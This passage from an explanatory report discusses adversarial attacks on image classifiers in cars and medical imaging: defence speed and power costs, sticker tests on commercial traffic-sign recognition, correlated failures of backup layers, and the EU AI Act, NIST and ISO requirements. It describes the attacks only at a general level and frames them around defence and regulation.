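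Some of the strongest-looking defences are much slower than that. Randomised smoothing with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds to classify an ImageNet picture, during which a car at 100 km/h would travel 4 metres. DiffPure took 10.56 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 picture, during which the car would travel almost 300 metres. Newer chips are faster, but cars also need to process larger pictures from several cameras. PatchCURE's fastest version slowed its network by only 1%, so it would fit into the available time much more easily, although it only protects against patches.

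A system can be fast on average and still have dangerous delays. Lin and colleagues recommend judging a system's speed by its worst case or its 99.99th percentile, the time within which it finishes 9,999 out of 10,000 frames. At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in 10,000 would occur about every 17 minutes. An attacker can also deliberately make every frame look suspicious, so a defence that does extra work only on suspicious frames must still meet its deadline when all of them are.

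### Power and heat

A developer can sometimes make up for a slow defence by adding chips, but a car has limited power and cooling for them. Lin and colleagues calculated that one processor and three graphics chips running at full load would reduce the range of a Chevrolet Bolt, an electric car, by 6%. The reduction rose to 11.5% when they included the power needed for cooling and data storage.

Cooling needs so much power because the computer has to sit inside the passenger cabin. Elsewhere in the car, the temperature can reach 105°C, while a typical processor can't run safely above 75°C. But a 1-kilowatt computer would heat the cabin by 10°C in a minute without additional cooling. Each 100 watts of computing needs about 77 watts of air conditioning to remove the heat.

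Lin and colleagues use the rule that every extra 400 watts reduces a petrol car's fuel economy by one mile per gallon. An additional 250-watt chip would need about 440 watts with cooling, so it would reduce fuel economy by slightly more than one mile per gallon. A large safety benefit may justify this, but the car would use more fuel on every journey.

These figures come from chips that are now at least eight years old. Newer chips do much more computation per watt, which makes defences easier to run, though carmakers may prefer to use the gain for larger networks or better cameras.

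### Tests on commercial cars

Researchers have attacked traffic-sign recognition more than most other safety-related uses of machine learning, because anyone can put a sticker on a sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car in real driving conditions, and the attackers didn't need to know the machine-learning model it used.

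That test covered a single system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from popular brands, from the 2023 or 2024 model year. They used three published methods to make stickers meant to hide STOP signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. Since they couldn't see inside the cars' software, they designed each sticker using one of two public models and relied on the sticker to fool the cars as well.

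The researchers drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons. Two cars recognised STOP signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. The researchers tested these five pairs of car and sign with the three methods and two public models, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run.

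| Attack method | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Successful runs on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |

Overall, 6.67% of the runs succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. All six successes came from two combinations, both involving the same car and a STOP sign, and each worked three times out of three. An attacker who knew about either combination could have fooled that car reliably, despite the low average success rate.

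With only three runs per combination, a method that fails every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 60%. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original researchers hadn't published their code, but the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the models they were designed for. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

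### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory after it is out of view. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. In laboratory tests, by contrast, researchers usually judge an attack by the share of video frames in which it works.

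If an attack works on each of n separate looks with probability s, and the looks are independent, the overall chance of success depends on what the attacker wants:

hiding a real sign: sⁿ

showing a fake sign: 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If an attack works on half of the car's looks at a sign (s = 0.5) and the car gets five looks, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but gets the car to accept a fake one 97% of the time. Remembering signs therefore makes it harder to hide a real sign but easier to pass off a fake one. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the model.

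Memory probably only partly explains why the attacks on the cars failed. The one car without memory resisted every STOP sign attack, and the car that missed the STOP sign had memory. The stickers may have been poor at fooling models that differed from the public models.

The low speed also helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 50 km/h it takes 3.6 seconds and can check for the sign far fewer times. A slow defence would reduce the number of checks further. Suppose a car checks ten frames a second for those 3.6 seconds, and a hiding attack works on 90% of frames. The chance that it works on all 36 is about 2%. If a defence cuts the attack's success rate to 80% per frame but makes the system four times slower, the car checks only nine frames, and the chance that it misses the sign in all of them rises to 13%.

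Frames taken moments apart are so similar that the real difference would be smaller. Still, a defence can improve accuracy on every picture yet make the whole system easier to attack. Developers should therefore test the defence in the full system, at its operating speed.

### Medical images

Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that some doctors and companies have a motive to attack medical classifiers, because they may both control the image and benefit from a wrong answer. If an insurer uses a classifier to decide whether to pay for a treatment, a dishonest clinic could alter a scan to get its claim approved. The researchers also showed that a change too small to notice could make a classifier label a harmless mole as malignant.

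The pixel-by-pixel attack used in benchmarks is more realistic here than on a road, because the clinic sends a digital file and doesn't have to print anything or worry about lighting and distance. It can also choose the most suitable picture from many patients. But a hospital can usually wait several seconds for an answer, so it could use a defence too slow for a car.

This argument concerns motives and technical possibility, and isn't evidence that such fraud is common. A clinic could also submit another patient's scan or lie about the symptoms. The most serious harm would come if doctors trusted the false result and treated a patient who didn't need treatment.

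### Easier ways to cause harm

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers had paid too much attention to tiny changes in pixels. Someone who wants cars to miss a STOP sign can knock it down or cover it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists some other options they described, such as rotating a picture or searching ordinary photographs for one the model already gets wrong. Training a model to resist small changes may not protect it from any of these.

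Reports of real attacks support this view. NIST (2025) gives the example of ID.me, a face-recognition service that US states used to check claims for unemployment benefits. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, including by people who wore masks or held up pictures or videos of someone else. According to prosecutors, one man later used wigs to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

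NIST also reports a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial system that detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. Of 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain, 100 were adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, covered or blurred parts of the images and hadn't computed the changes with an optimisation method. But the sample included only uncertain pages, so a more sophisticated attack that made the system confidently wrong wouldn't have appeared in it.

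The objection is a good reason for developers to deal with simpler attacks first, since defending against changes of 8/255 achieves little if a mask or a wig still works. It is a weaker reason to ignore computed attacks altogether. A missing STOP sign also endangers human drivers, so someone will probably report it. A sign with a few stickers looks normal to people, so it could stay up for months and affect only self-driving cars. Such attacks are also likely to become easier to compute as AI agents get better at writing attack code.

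### When backups fail together

A system can be safer than any of its parts if a second part catches the first one's mistakes. For two layers of protection, the chance that an attack beats both is

chance of beating the first × chance of beating the second once the first has failed

If an attack beats each of two independent layers 10% of the time, it beats both 1% of the time, and a third such layer would reduce this to 0.1%. These rates are too low if whatever fools the first layer also tends to fool the others.

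Similar neural networks often fail together. In an experiment that Goodfellow cites, Liu and colleagues made adversarial examples that fooled four ImageNet networks, then tried them on a fifth. Whichever network they left out classified at most 6% of the pictures correctly. If a second layer of defence fails 94% of the time when the first does, two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 9.4% of the time, so the second adds almost no protection. None of the networks in the experiment had any defence, and the changes to the pictures were about twice the usual size, so well-defended networks might fail together less often.

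The FAA tells aircraft manufacturers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely this is, and to design the aircraft so that the result isn't catastrophic. It treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A carmaker following these rules would assume that someone will fool the camera's classifier and make sure that the car still doesn't crash.

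Different kinds of sensor are more likely to fail independently than several copies of a network. A sticker that hides a pedestrian from a camera has no obvious effect on radar. For a STOP sign, a stored map could be a better backup than radar, which can't read the sign. However, NIST warns that attackers can also target several types of input at once. Its guide cites evidence that combining pictures with text can make a model more resilient, but also evidence that such models are vulnerable when an attacker alters both.

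To find out whether a backup helps, developers should test it on the inputs that defeat the first layer, and then attack all the layers together. Testing each layer separately would miss the most important failures, in which one input defeats every layer. Carlini and Wagner showed how effective such a joint attack can be when they broke ten detectors in 2017.

Human checks work best when there is time for them. A security analyst can look at a suspicious web page for a minute, and a radiologist can examine a scan again, but a driver who takes 2.2 seconds to reach full braking at 100 km/h travels up to 60 metres in that time. A system that alerts a human only when its confidence is low can also miss attacks, because attacked networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. Aviation calls this a latent failure because nobody notices it when it happens.

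The traffic-sign systems that Wang and colleagues tested have a human check, because they show signs to a driver who can also see the road. A successful attack on one of them is much less dangerous than the same attack on a self-driving car. This protection is weaker if the driver has learned to rely on the display.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour, with technical measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. Under the article, redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, can help make a system robust.

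The EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and no standard attack, but it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte et al., identifies several shortcomings in these rules and argues that their legal terms need a clearer connection to machine-learning research.

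Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that developers need were late. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as some biometric identification systems.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

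Most systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities that use high-risk systems have until 2 August 2030 to make sure the systems comply. A hospital could therefore keep using an older image classifier for some time without having to meet Article 15.

Article 15 still doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Instead, the European Commission's text of *Article 109* requires officials who write detailed rules for AI safety components in motor vehicles to take the high-risk requirements into account. Under the 2026 changes, a system has a safety function only if its developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a traffic-sign display sold as a convenience for drivers may not qualify.

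NIST's guide is voluntary, so it has no compliance deadline. It advises developers to test defences with strong adaptive attacks. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematical proofs about a network's output) as the most promising methods, and notes that all three require extra computation. Formal verification is still hard to apply to large networks.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and on a second standard for hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it support their claim that a system is safe with evidence from its whole development, including its training data and tests. A carmaker that adds a slow defence would need to show that the protection is worth the delay.
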